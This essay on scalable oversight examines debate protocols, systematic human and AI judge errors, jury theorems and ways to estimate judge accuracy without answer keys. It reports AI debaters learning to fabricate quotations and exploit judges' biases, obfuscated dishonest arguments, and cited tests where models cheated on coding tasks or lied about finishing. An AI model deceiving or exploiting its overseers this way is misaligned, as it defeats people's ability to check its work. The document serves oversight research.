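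Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic's objections to at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, the objections grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. This would have brought J close to zero. The limit prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

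They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen at once because training improves the solver as long as J is positive. A critic can therefore make the judge much harsher on both correct and wrong solutions before training starts to make the solver worse.

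Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, replies made no measurable difference. Replies may matter more once a critic has learned to fabricate evidence.

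In a further test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver ended up about as accurate as before, probably because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. The premise predicts this result when the judge leans towards the truth. The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so the experiment shows that a judge that starts out informative can remain so under debate. It did not test whether debate can correct a judge that starts out preferring wrong answers.

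### When debate repairs a mistake and when it entrenches one

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. Most of the evidence fits this. The classifier with six pixels had no information about the rest of the image, and people who were unsure of their answers about COVID-19 were the easiest to correct. Claude Sonnet 4, which held a belief given in its instructions, became slightly more wrong.

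A debater that knows the right answer may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on correct answers. It learned to assess solutions accurately when trained to say whether they were right, but improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the right verdict. They attribute the slow improvement to a stubborn or inconsistent judge. More capable debaters would not necessarily solve this problem.

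What debaters learn also depends on how many judges share the mistake. In the pooled results of Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges with the true belief were right 64.6% of the time before a debate and 70.2% after it, while judges with the false belief were right 28.0% of the time before and 44.1% after. A mixed group would therefore do better than chance before a debate only if fewer than about 40% of its members held the false belief, but after a debate it would do so as long as fewer than about 77% did. If debaters don't know which kind of judge they face, debate nearly doubles the share of mistaken judges that a group can contain before lying becomes the winning strategy.

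If debaters can tell which judges are mistaken, that margin disappears, because a lie wins 56% of the time with judges who hold the false belief. Gapminder found that nearly everyone is mistaken about global poverty, and the margin would disappear on a topic like that too. The debaters in this calculation had not trained to win, and they had to argue for the statements the experimenters assigned. With practice, honest debaters might find the one objection that a mistaken judge will accept, but dishonest debaters might also learn which topics have no such objection.

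## Can an oversight protocol survive systematic errors in unknown places?

Dishonest debaters can easily see how to exploit judges who are wrong about a whole topic. Designers of oversight methods hope for an easier case, in which people are right about nearly every small question and wrong about a few that nobody has identified. Those few errors can still decide a debate, because the debaters choose which small questions people answer.

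### How one wrong answer decides a hard question

Recursive oversight keeps splitting a hard question until a person can answer each piece, as in the earlier debate about prime numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a code change too large to review in full. One AI writes the code, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library function. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The person then only has to check which version the live system runs.

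This saves a lot of work, but the verdict on the whole program now depends on one answer. If the person looks in the wrong configuration file, faulty code passes.

Suppose an argument needs twenty answers from a judge who is 95% accurate on each question, with independent errors. The judge has a J of +0.90 but gets all twenty right only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To get all twenty right 95% of the time, the judge would need 99.7% accuracy on each.

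Taking the majority of five attempts at each question would raise the 36% to 98% if the errors were random noise, but would not change it if people were always wrong about the same one question in twenty. Assuming that errors are independent across questions is pessimistic, though, because if they cluster, more arguments will contain none.

The judge in a debate may have to answer only one of the twenty questions, but a debater chooses which one. A dishonest challenger who knows the judge's errors can attack a true claim at a step the judge will get wrong, and 64% of these arguments contain at least one such step. Similarly, if a debater defending a false claim can choose among twenty arguments with one false step each, there is a 64% chance that the judge will accept at least one of the false steps. If she uses that argument, an opponent who raises only honest objections will lose.

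### What the theory of debate assumes about people

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, treats debate as a shortcut through a much longer procedure in which people would answer every small question. Safety depends on whether the full procedure would give a safe result, even if slightly changed, and on whether training debaters leads to such a result. Systematic human bias can make the full procedure unsafe even without debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI, lists "good human input" among the conditions debate needs.

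Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest debater can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. In their protocol, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can give many subclaims a low probability, and she can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong. The paper proves that an honest Bob can beat false arguments on average with about as much computation as Alice uses.

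An honest Alice wins only if she has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. An argument that needs twenty independent subclaims to be true is unstable, because lowering the probability of each from 99% to 95% lowers the probability that all are true from 82% to 36%. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

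The mathematics represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The right answer to a hard question is whatever a checking procedure would conclude if it could consult the oracle as needed. The theorem therefore shows that debate can recover the conclusion people would reach with enough time, whether or not that conclusion is true. If everyone wrongly believes that a library function is safe, the protocol will reproduce the mistake. Stability helps with small errors in the probabilities, but a reversed verdict is a large error because it changes a subclaim from true to false. UK AISI says the protocol has not been tested empirically and asks for trials with human participants.

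*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that two AI consultants answer a question and that the judge is less capable than at least one of them. It also assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree, so a mistake they both make would almost always pass. When they disagree, the judge is assumed to nearly always pick one of their two answers, but the paper doesn't specify which, so a judge who always picked the worse one would satisfy the assumption.

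### Letting the challenger rewrite some answers

In May 2025, Irving suggested making the protocol itself tolerate some human error. His proposal, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, has four steps:

1. Treat the person as an oracle that may give different answers to the same question on different occasions, with some probability for each.
2. Start with a procedure that would be safe if the person made no errors, or perhaps only random ones.
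3. Assume that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each one comes up in some distribution μ. Assume nothing about where the errors are.
4. Have Alice argue for a claim and Bob against it. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the procedure asks one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

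If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice would win only when she had an argument that survived any such set of changes.

The rule guards against false claims because Bob can pick the set of questions that the person actually gets wrong. If Alice's argument depends on the mistaken belief about the library function, Bob picks the questions that people get wrong about it and supplies the right answers, and her argument fails. The protocol's designers don't need to know where the errors are, though Bob does.

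The disadvantage is that Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If Alice needs twenty particular answers, he can defeat her by changing one, so her argument needs enough extra support to survive his changes. Suppose μ contains 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change 100 answers. If Alice needs a majority and has 201 answers in her favour, she still wins by 101 to 100. But if μ contains a billion questions, Bob can change ten million answers, and she needs more than twenty million in her favour. Random sampling could help with some claims, because if the procedure samples questions from μ after Bob has chosen which answers to change, he will have changed only about 1% of the answers in the sample.

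Bob's set could be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, whom he calls Cliff, once the debaters know the main question. Asking Cliff about a question shows whether it is in the set. Resetting him each time stops him from changing his choices as the debate develops. Asking him about a sample of questions from μ shows whether he is within the limit. Alice also knows what Cliff would say, so she may be able to choose an argument that avoids his set.

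Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to let him do it gradually. Different parts of the debate may use the same questions, so Cliff can't simply divide his allowance among the parts. Irving is also unsure how well the method would work with debaters with limited computing power, who could use only sets of errors they could describe efficiently.

### Rare errors that become common

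The guarantee also depends on which distribution of questions ε refers to. Suppose that people are always wrong on 1% of natural questions and always right on the rest, so their accuracy on natural questions is 99%. If 60% of the questions in trained debates come from that 1%, their accuracy on those debates is 40%, which makes J −0.20 on a balanced set.

A debater may not need much freedom to reach 60%. If a debate has 92 points to dispute, each with an independent 1% chance of being one that people get wrong, then about 60% of debates will contain at least one such point. With 69 points, about 50% will. A large program could easily contain that many. The debater must still know which points people get wrong, but training that rewards winning can teach this, much as RLHF selects for mistakes that judges approve.

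Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can find the induced one by recording the questions that trained debaters raise. In this example, however, ε measured on the induced distribution would be 60%. Bob could then change most of the answers in a typical debate, and few true claims would survive. The new rule would also change what the debaters learn to ask, so developers would have to measure ε again.

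Measuring ε on natural questions instead lets Bob correct every human error with his 1%, as safety requires. But trained debaters may raise questions so unusual that together they make up less than 1% of the natural distribution. Bob could then change every answer in the debate, and hardly any claim, true or false, would win.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

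Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. They could compare those answers with ordinary judges' answers, provided they know μ, which he admits is hard. If they found no errors in 299 random questions, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. However, the comparison would not detect errors that the expert team shared with the judges.

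His other suggestion was to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It finds the most human error the method can guard against while the system still makes progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. If progress stops at ε = 0.5% and people are wrong on 2% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

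Dai also doubted that many claims could survive Bob's changes. As an analogy, he replaced the person with an oracle that knows whether any program will eventually stop running, and imagined a debate about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can change all of them. Alice then has little chance unless she can settle the question without the oracle.

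Irving's reply didn't address this objection. Dai asked whether Bob chooses after seeing the main question, and in the version with Cliff he does. Making Bob choose earlier would prevent such targeting, but he would then have to anticipate people's errors on every subject. The objection seems strongest for narrow claims, such as whether a particular AI system is safe, because few natural questions bear on them.

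Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought human error was too complicated for this kind of model. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, many of them nearly random, whereas manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. This complicates Irving's assumption because a debater might cause errors as well as find them. Dearnaley proposed having AI systems study these errors and correct for them, but only systems that already aimed to do the research well could be trusted with it.

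### How people answer the small questions

Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to the psychology of the judgements that AI training depends on. They identify five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise.

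Several of these would be problems for Irving's assumption. Limited expertise concentrates errors in specialised subjects, where people most need help from AI. Where values conflict, there may be no agreed right answer, in which case ε has no clear meaning. The same person may also answer a question differently depending on its context. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, give the example of irrelevant alternatives that change which of two options people prefer. A debater who controls the presentation could therefore turn a question that people usually get right into one they get wrong.

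A jury might make fewer errors than a single judge, but pooling verdicts can't remove an error that all the jurors share. UK AISI's research agenda proposes testing whether it helps to pool verdicts, give confident ones more weight, or let jurors discuss a question first.

Splitting a task can also make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, Google's Gemini model divided each question into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the person. The most common answer among three people was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% without help. But on questions that Gemini had got wrong in a separate test, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it.

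One likely reason is that Gemini left people little to do except review its work. On questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of participants might explain some of the fall.

Shi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, reported in *Toward human-AI complementarity across diverse tasks* (2026), in which splitting completely failed to detect deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask correctly and still missed the deception. Irving's protocol wouldn't help here, because it assumes the procedure is safe when people make no errors.

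### When AI systems do the safety research

Irving says that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If that optimism affects their judgments, their errors would tend to favour approval. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, he and three colleagues at UK AISI, led by Aleksandr Bowkis, argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the AIs doing the research weren't trying to sabotage it.

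The plan they examine has each generation of AI agents help people study the next. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Their argument has six main premises:

1. The estimate must be accurate as well as low before developers can safely rely on it.
2. Producing it requires judgements that have no clear criteria and on which people are systematically wrong.
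3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems carry it out.
4. Reviewers will find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research.
5. Trial and error can't be relied on to correct them, because developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.
6. More human feedback won't train the errors away, because human approval is unreliable on these tasks.

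The second premise covers two kinds of judgement. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to decide how much substitutes such as honesty tests reveal about it. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistake. Suppose that scheming starts at even odds and each of ten papers would halve those odds on its own. The probability of scheming falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if they all repeat the same evidence. Treating them as independent in the second case would make the assessment far too confident, even if every paper were sound.

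Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise besides selection for approval. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to repeat each other's errors. AI agents can produce more research than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.

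This premise doesn't show that more errors will remain after review. Suppose that 100 human papers contain 20 serious errors and reviewers catch 75% of them, while 100 AI papers contain 8 and reviewers catch 25%. That leaves 5 errors in the human papers and 6 in the AI papers. The larger volume of AI research could matter more than the difference in detection, since 1,000 AI papers would leave 60 errors at the same rates.

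The second premise is also hard to assess without measurements. Systematically flawed judgement isn't necessarily worse than random, and approval from reviewers with a positive J would still be some evidence that research was sound. Bowkis and colleagues support the premise partly with episodes from the history of science, such as physicists' long belief in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. They also cite 2026 tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing 29% of the time, but they acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

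Physicists did eventually abandon the aether, so the history of science can also support the opposite conclusion. But under the fifth premise, safety research may not get a second chance. A reader's comment on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly contrasts safety research with research that makes AI more capable, which can be judged by results such as revenue and can recover from failure. The contrast is weaker for errors about today's systems, because researchers can often discover such errors without a catastrophe. It is stronger if methods that work on these systems stop working on more capable ones.

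AI systems might learn good judgement from tasks with checkable answers and apply it elsewhere. They already write well, for example, though good writing is hard to define precisely. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly easily, so developers could train for it directly. Nobody can confirm that good judgement has carried over to safety research without some way of judging that research.

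Splitting the work into smaller judgements could still help if each is easier than the whole. But experts may disagree even on a smaller judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new system. Existing oversight methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain results whose errors are correlated. Selecting a few key papers would make this easier, but would require trusting whoever selected them.

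The 2026 position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* is also sceptical of automation. It disputes the assumption that more capable AI will speed up safety research in step with the risks. Some forecasters have used that assumption to argue that most of the work could happen within 6 to 12 months.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge but other people can't, or on finished research whose results the AI systems haven't seen. They also propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, looks for them. This would measure how many planted errors reviewers miss, although the errors that training produces might differ from the planted ones.

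## Can a shared error be outvoted or detected?

Having many judges vote on each question, or measuring how often they agree, can fail to catch errors that nobody thought to plant. If most judges are wrong about a question, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge. Agreement rates can't distinguish judges who are all usually right from judges who are all usually wrong, so a developer needs information from outside the group to tell which is the case.

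### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out when a jury is more reliable than its members. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that the voters' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows. If 101 such voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

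To see why, add two voters to a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if a single vote decided it. Suppose the other votes cancel out, so that one existing voter decides. The new voters turn a wrong result into a right one if that voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*². They turn a right result into a wrong one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². The first probability is larger than the second when *p* is above 50% and smaller when *p* is below 50%.

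If judges are worse than random, each added pair makes the majority vote less accurate. If 101 judges are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, so a developer would do better to ask just one of them.

Real voters' errors are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes still have common causes, such as the same evidence or training. Errors may be independent among questions where all of these causes are the same. But on some of those questions the shared evidence is misleading, and most voters will be wrong. A very large group is therefore right only about as often as its shared evidence supports the right answer.

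The judges from the earlier reward-model example show what this does to a vote. Each is right 90% of the time on the easy 80% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, with independent errors within each kind:

| Number of judges | Majority right, easy questions | Majority right, misleading questions | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 22% | 82% |
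| 5 | 99% | 16% | 83% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Five is the best number here. Beyond that, results on the easy questions barely improve, while results on the misleading ones keep getting worse until J reaches −1. Voting after a debate had a similarly uneven effect in Carro and colleagues' experiments, mainly helping groups in which most members held the true belief.

### When jurors make the same mistakes

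Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested juries of AI models on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. They formed some juries by asking one model the same question several times. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, scored 46.3% when asked once, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five.

The correlation between jurors' errors in the Qwen3 juries was between 0.94 and 0.97, which implies that two verdicts on the same pair matched at least 97% of the time. The extra votes therefore neither corrected the first vote's errors nor compounded them. If the errors had been independent, the reverse of Condorcet's theorem would have lowered the score to about 44% with three jurors and 43% with five. The score for a single judge has a 95% interval of 41.6% to 51.1%, which includes 50%, so the model may have been very consistent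 but no better or worse than chance.

Juries made up of several models have a milder form of the same problem. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average verdict is about as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

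*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors, so a developer can't remove them just by choosing a more varied panel. Voting also adds little when the judges are already good. In *SLMJURY*, by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), small models checked answers against a reference solution, and the best was right almost 90% of the time. A majority vote among three of the top models added only 0.06 percentage points.

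The correlation measures how similar a panel's verdicts are, but not whether they are right. Lowering it helps a panel with a positive J and hurts one with a negative J, because when judges are worse than random, their majority vote is more likely to be wrong if they judge independently.

Unanimity is even weaker evidence if the judges have discussed the question. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI judges decide whether programs were correct, and checked their verdicts by running the programs. On 291 programs, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Asking the judges to reconsider without showing them each other's verdicts produced about 80% of that rise. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented from two-thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, but after three rounds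 every wrong verdict was unanimous. Developers who want to use disagreement as a warning should therefore record it before the judges confer or reconsider.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a reversal

Let a judge's verdict be +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and let the truth be +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. We assume that half of the outputs are correct, that each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, and that the judges' errors are independent. A judge's verdict then equals the truth, with the sign flipped if the judge is wrong.

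If two judges' verdicts are multiplied together, the truth cancels out, because both (+1)² and (−1)² equal 1. The product is +1 if both judges are right or both are wrong, and −1 if only one is right. It averages J₁ × J₂, so:

agreement rate = (1 + J₁J₂)/2

Any two judges who are each right 70% of the time (J = +0.40) agree on (1 + 0.40 × 0.40)/2 = 58% of the outputs. So do any two who are each right 30% of the time (J = −0.40), because multiplying their J values cancels the minus signs.

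Looking at more than two judges at once doesn't help. Three judges at 70% are all right on 34.3% of the outputs and all wrong on 2.7%, so they are unanimous on 37%. For three judges at 30%, those two figures swap and the total stays the same. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, point out that every possible pattern of verdicts remains exactly as likely if every judge's J changes sign. Collecting more verdicts would only give a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous pattern.

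A single reversed judge among informative ones is much easier to find than a group that is reversed as a whole. A judge who is right 30% of the time agrees with each judge who is right 70% of the time on only 42% of the outputs, and so stands out as the one who usually disagrees.

If correct and incorrect outputs aren't evenly split, knowing the share that are correct can show whether judges are better or worse than random. If 80% are correct, judges with 70% accuracy approve 62% of the outputs, while judges with 30% accuracy approve 38%. But if nobody knows the share, an approval rate of 38% could equally come from judges with 70% accuracy who saw a batch in which only 20% were correct. This check also fails for the comparisons used in RLHF if the two responses appear in random order, because the better one is then on the left half the time, and judges with either accuracy pick the left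 one half the time.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians have nonetheless found ways to learn a great deal from verdicts alone. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a method for working out the truth about patients from imperfect records of their answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing, in which many people label the same data online for small payments. The method goes through these steps:

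1. Guess the right answers, usually by taking the majority verdict on each question.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy by comparing their verdicts with those answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to judges who now appear accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest version, a judge with accuracy *a* gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The weight is 2.2 for a judge who is right 90% of the time, zero for one who guesses, and −0.85 for one who is right 30% of the time, whose approval therefore counts as evidence against an output. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) shows that the method can find the right answers when most judges are guessing and majority voting fails.

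If the first guesses are mostly wrong, the same steps make reversed judges appear accurate, give them more weight and confirm the wrong answers. Gao and Zhou prove that their version ends up close to either the true labels or their exact opposites. They choose between the two by assuming that the judges' average accuracy is above 50%. An error bound for *Snorkel* (2017), a system that creates training data by combining rough labelling rules, relies on the same assumption.

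Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid the need for a first guess. Their spectral method starts from the covariance between each pair of judges, which measures how far their verdicts vary together. If the judges' errors are independent once the truth is given, then:

covariance = J₁ × J₂ × (1 − *b*²)

Here *b* is the share of correct outputs minus the share of wrong ones. Because *b* is the same for every pair of judges, each judge can be given one number so that the covariance between any two judges is the product of their numbers. The method finds these numbers from the leading eigenvector of the covariance table, whose entries are proportional to the judges' Js. Unlike simple agreement rates, the method allows for response bias and unbalanced sets.

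Three judges are enough to show how this works when half of the outputs are correct and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. Suppose that A and B agree on 70% of the outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 60%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives the products of their Js: 0.40, 0.32 and 0.20. Then:

J_A² = (J_A J_B × J_A J_C) / J_B J_C = (0.40 × 0.32)/0.20 = 0.64

A's J is therefore either +0.80 or −0.80. In the first case the three judges are right 90%, 75% and 70% of the time, and in the second 10%, 25% and 30%. The calculation needs no known right answers, but it can't determine which case is true. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing between the two by assuming that most judges are better than random, while Bonald and Combes assume that the average J is positive. An improved version of the spectral method is still in use, for example in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised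 and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which analyses data from particle colliders.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) shows that if nothing is known about the experts, no way of combining their opinions has a better worst case than tossing a coin. If every expert is known to beat a coin by some margin, majority voting has the best worst case. That condition is often reasonable to assume for ordinary labelling work. According to *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016), crowd workers have been found, at worst, to answer at random rather than favour wrong answers.

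But the assumption can be true overall and still fail on the misleading questions. The judges in the earlier table are right 78% of the time, well above 50%. Any two of them agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the misleading ones, or 77% overall. A method that assumes each judge is equally accurate on every question would estimate their accuracy at 87%, nine points too high, because it counts agreement on wrong answers as evidence of skill. It would also mislabel most of the misleading questions with high confidence.

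Parisi and colleagues consider a cartel of judges who base their answers on a shared target instead of the truth. A small cartel leaves a second pattern in the covariances, but the spectral method still works fairly well. People who share a misconception would leave a similar pattern without conspiring. If they outnumbered everyone else, their misconception could become the main pattern, and the method would treat it as the truth.

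### Confidence follows the majority

Judges can also report how sure they are, which might seem to reveal when the majority is wrong. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, asked 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each. For every answer, they gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. He then grouped the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students had chosen the same answer, and whether it was right:

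| Majority's answer | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 35 | 77.8% | 80.6% | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | +0.04 |
| Clearly wrong | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

On the 13 questions where the majority was clearly wrong, J was −0.54, and students were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Guessing would have produced only one or two such questions, so luck can't explain all 13. But Koriat deliberately included deceptive questions, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are elsewhere.

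He concludes that confidence tracks how popular an answer is, even though the students didn't know what others had chosen. He attributes this to people drawing on much the same facts and associations, and feeling sure when most of what comes to mind supports the same answer. For example, many people asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney can think of far more about Sydney. The students also chose the more popular answers faster, whether right or wrong, so response time would be no better than confidence as a warning of error.

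*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested people on which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. It then paired people who had never met and took the more confident member's answer. On questions that most people got right, this rule was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member of each pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident one.

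A developer who knew which questions misled most people could therefore do better by following the less confident judge on those questions. When the British Psychological Society asked the psychologist Ralph Hertwig about the result, he wondered whether any cue could identify such questions in advance. The surprisingly popular method is a way to look for one in people's predictions of how others will answer.

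### What fixes the sign

The most direct evidence comes from gold questions. To plan a test, a developer has to choose how small a reversal it should detect. Suppose that a judge's true accuracy is *a*, and that the test should have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of gold questions needed is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)))² / (0.5 − *a*)²

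| True accuracy | J | Gold questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.40 | about 50 |
| 40% | −0.20 | about 190 |
| 45% | −0.10 | about 780 |
| 49% | −0.02 | about 19,600 |

In a debate, lying is already the better strategy when the judge is right only 49% of the time, but detecting so small a bias would take more gold questions (questions with known answers) than most people could supply.

The numbers in the table refer to separate questions. Asking ten judges the same 78 questions also produces 780 verdicts, but if their errors were as correlated as those in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, those verdicts would provide only as much evidence as about 270 independent ones.

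A developer needs fewer gold questions when combining them with the methods that need no answer key. If agreement rates have already shown that a judge is right either 70% or 30% of the time, the developer only has to find out which, and 15 gold questions are enough to do that correctly 95% of the time. The developer would still need a separate set for each kind of question.

Outcomes that become known later can serve the same purpose. J is positive exactly when the outputs a judge approved turn out to be correct more often than those the judge rejected. So following up only the approved outputs can't determine the sign of J, as with the research lab that tested only the ideas it liked. Also checking a random sample of the rejected outputs would determine it. The disadvantage is the delay, since an AI system may finish training on the verdicts long before anyone knows whether they were correct.

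Experts can supply the answers for tasks that most people find hard but specialists can handle, such as questions about surgery or contract law. They don't have to be perfect. If they are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent of the judge's, a judge who is right 30% of the time will agree with them on 34% of the questions, and the number of questions needed rises from about 50 to about 75. The greater risk is that the experts share the judges' mistake, as with the expert teams that Irving suggested.

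A computer can check some outputs, such as programs, without a human answer key. Shu replaced one of the seven judges' votes with the result of running part of each program's test suite. This changed 8 of 2,037 panel decisions before the debate, all for the better, and none after it. A reliable check is more useful for measuring or overruling the judges than as a single vote that they can outvote.

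### When the hard questions have no answer key

Somebody must already know the answer to a gold question, so gold questions tend to be easier than the questions on which people fear a reversal. Judges who are right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of misleading ones would score 87% on a test with one misleading question in 20, and 90% on a test with none. Adding more easy questions to the second test would make the 90% estimate more precise, but the test still wouldn't measure accuracy on misleading questions.

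Yang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of questions matters. On PandaLM, a set of ordinary comparisons with human labels, Qwen3-1.7B agreed with the labels 77.9% of the time and the much larger Qwen3-32B 76.9%. On PandaLM alone, the two would have seemed equally good. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, the small model scored 46.3% and the large one 67.8%. GLM-5.1, a model from another company, scored 90.0%, so the pairs could be judged.

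LLMBar is close to the kind of test needed, but it has too few pairs to show that a judge is slightly worse than random. Confirming this for a judge with a true accuracy of 46.3% would take about 1,400 pairs, more than three times as many as LLMBar has. Laddha and colleagues cite a similar result from JudgeBench, another set of difficult comparisons, where GPT-4o, an older model, did little better than guessing on hard pairs. Both results concern AI judges, and people may not be misled by the same pairs.

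Yang and colleagues also used two tests that need no answer key. Swapping the order of the two responses changed Qwen3-1.7B's verdict 32% of the time, and adding irrelevant padding revealed a strong preference for longer responses. A judge who fails such tests is relying on something other than quality, but passing them doesn't rule out a reversal, because a judge with a firm false belief would give the same wrong verdict in either order.

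People tend to score near chance on questions that are merely hard, as Koriat's students did on the 57 questions with no clear majority. A test for reversal therefore needs misleading questions as well as hard ones, and their writer has to know or guess what misleads the judges.

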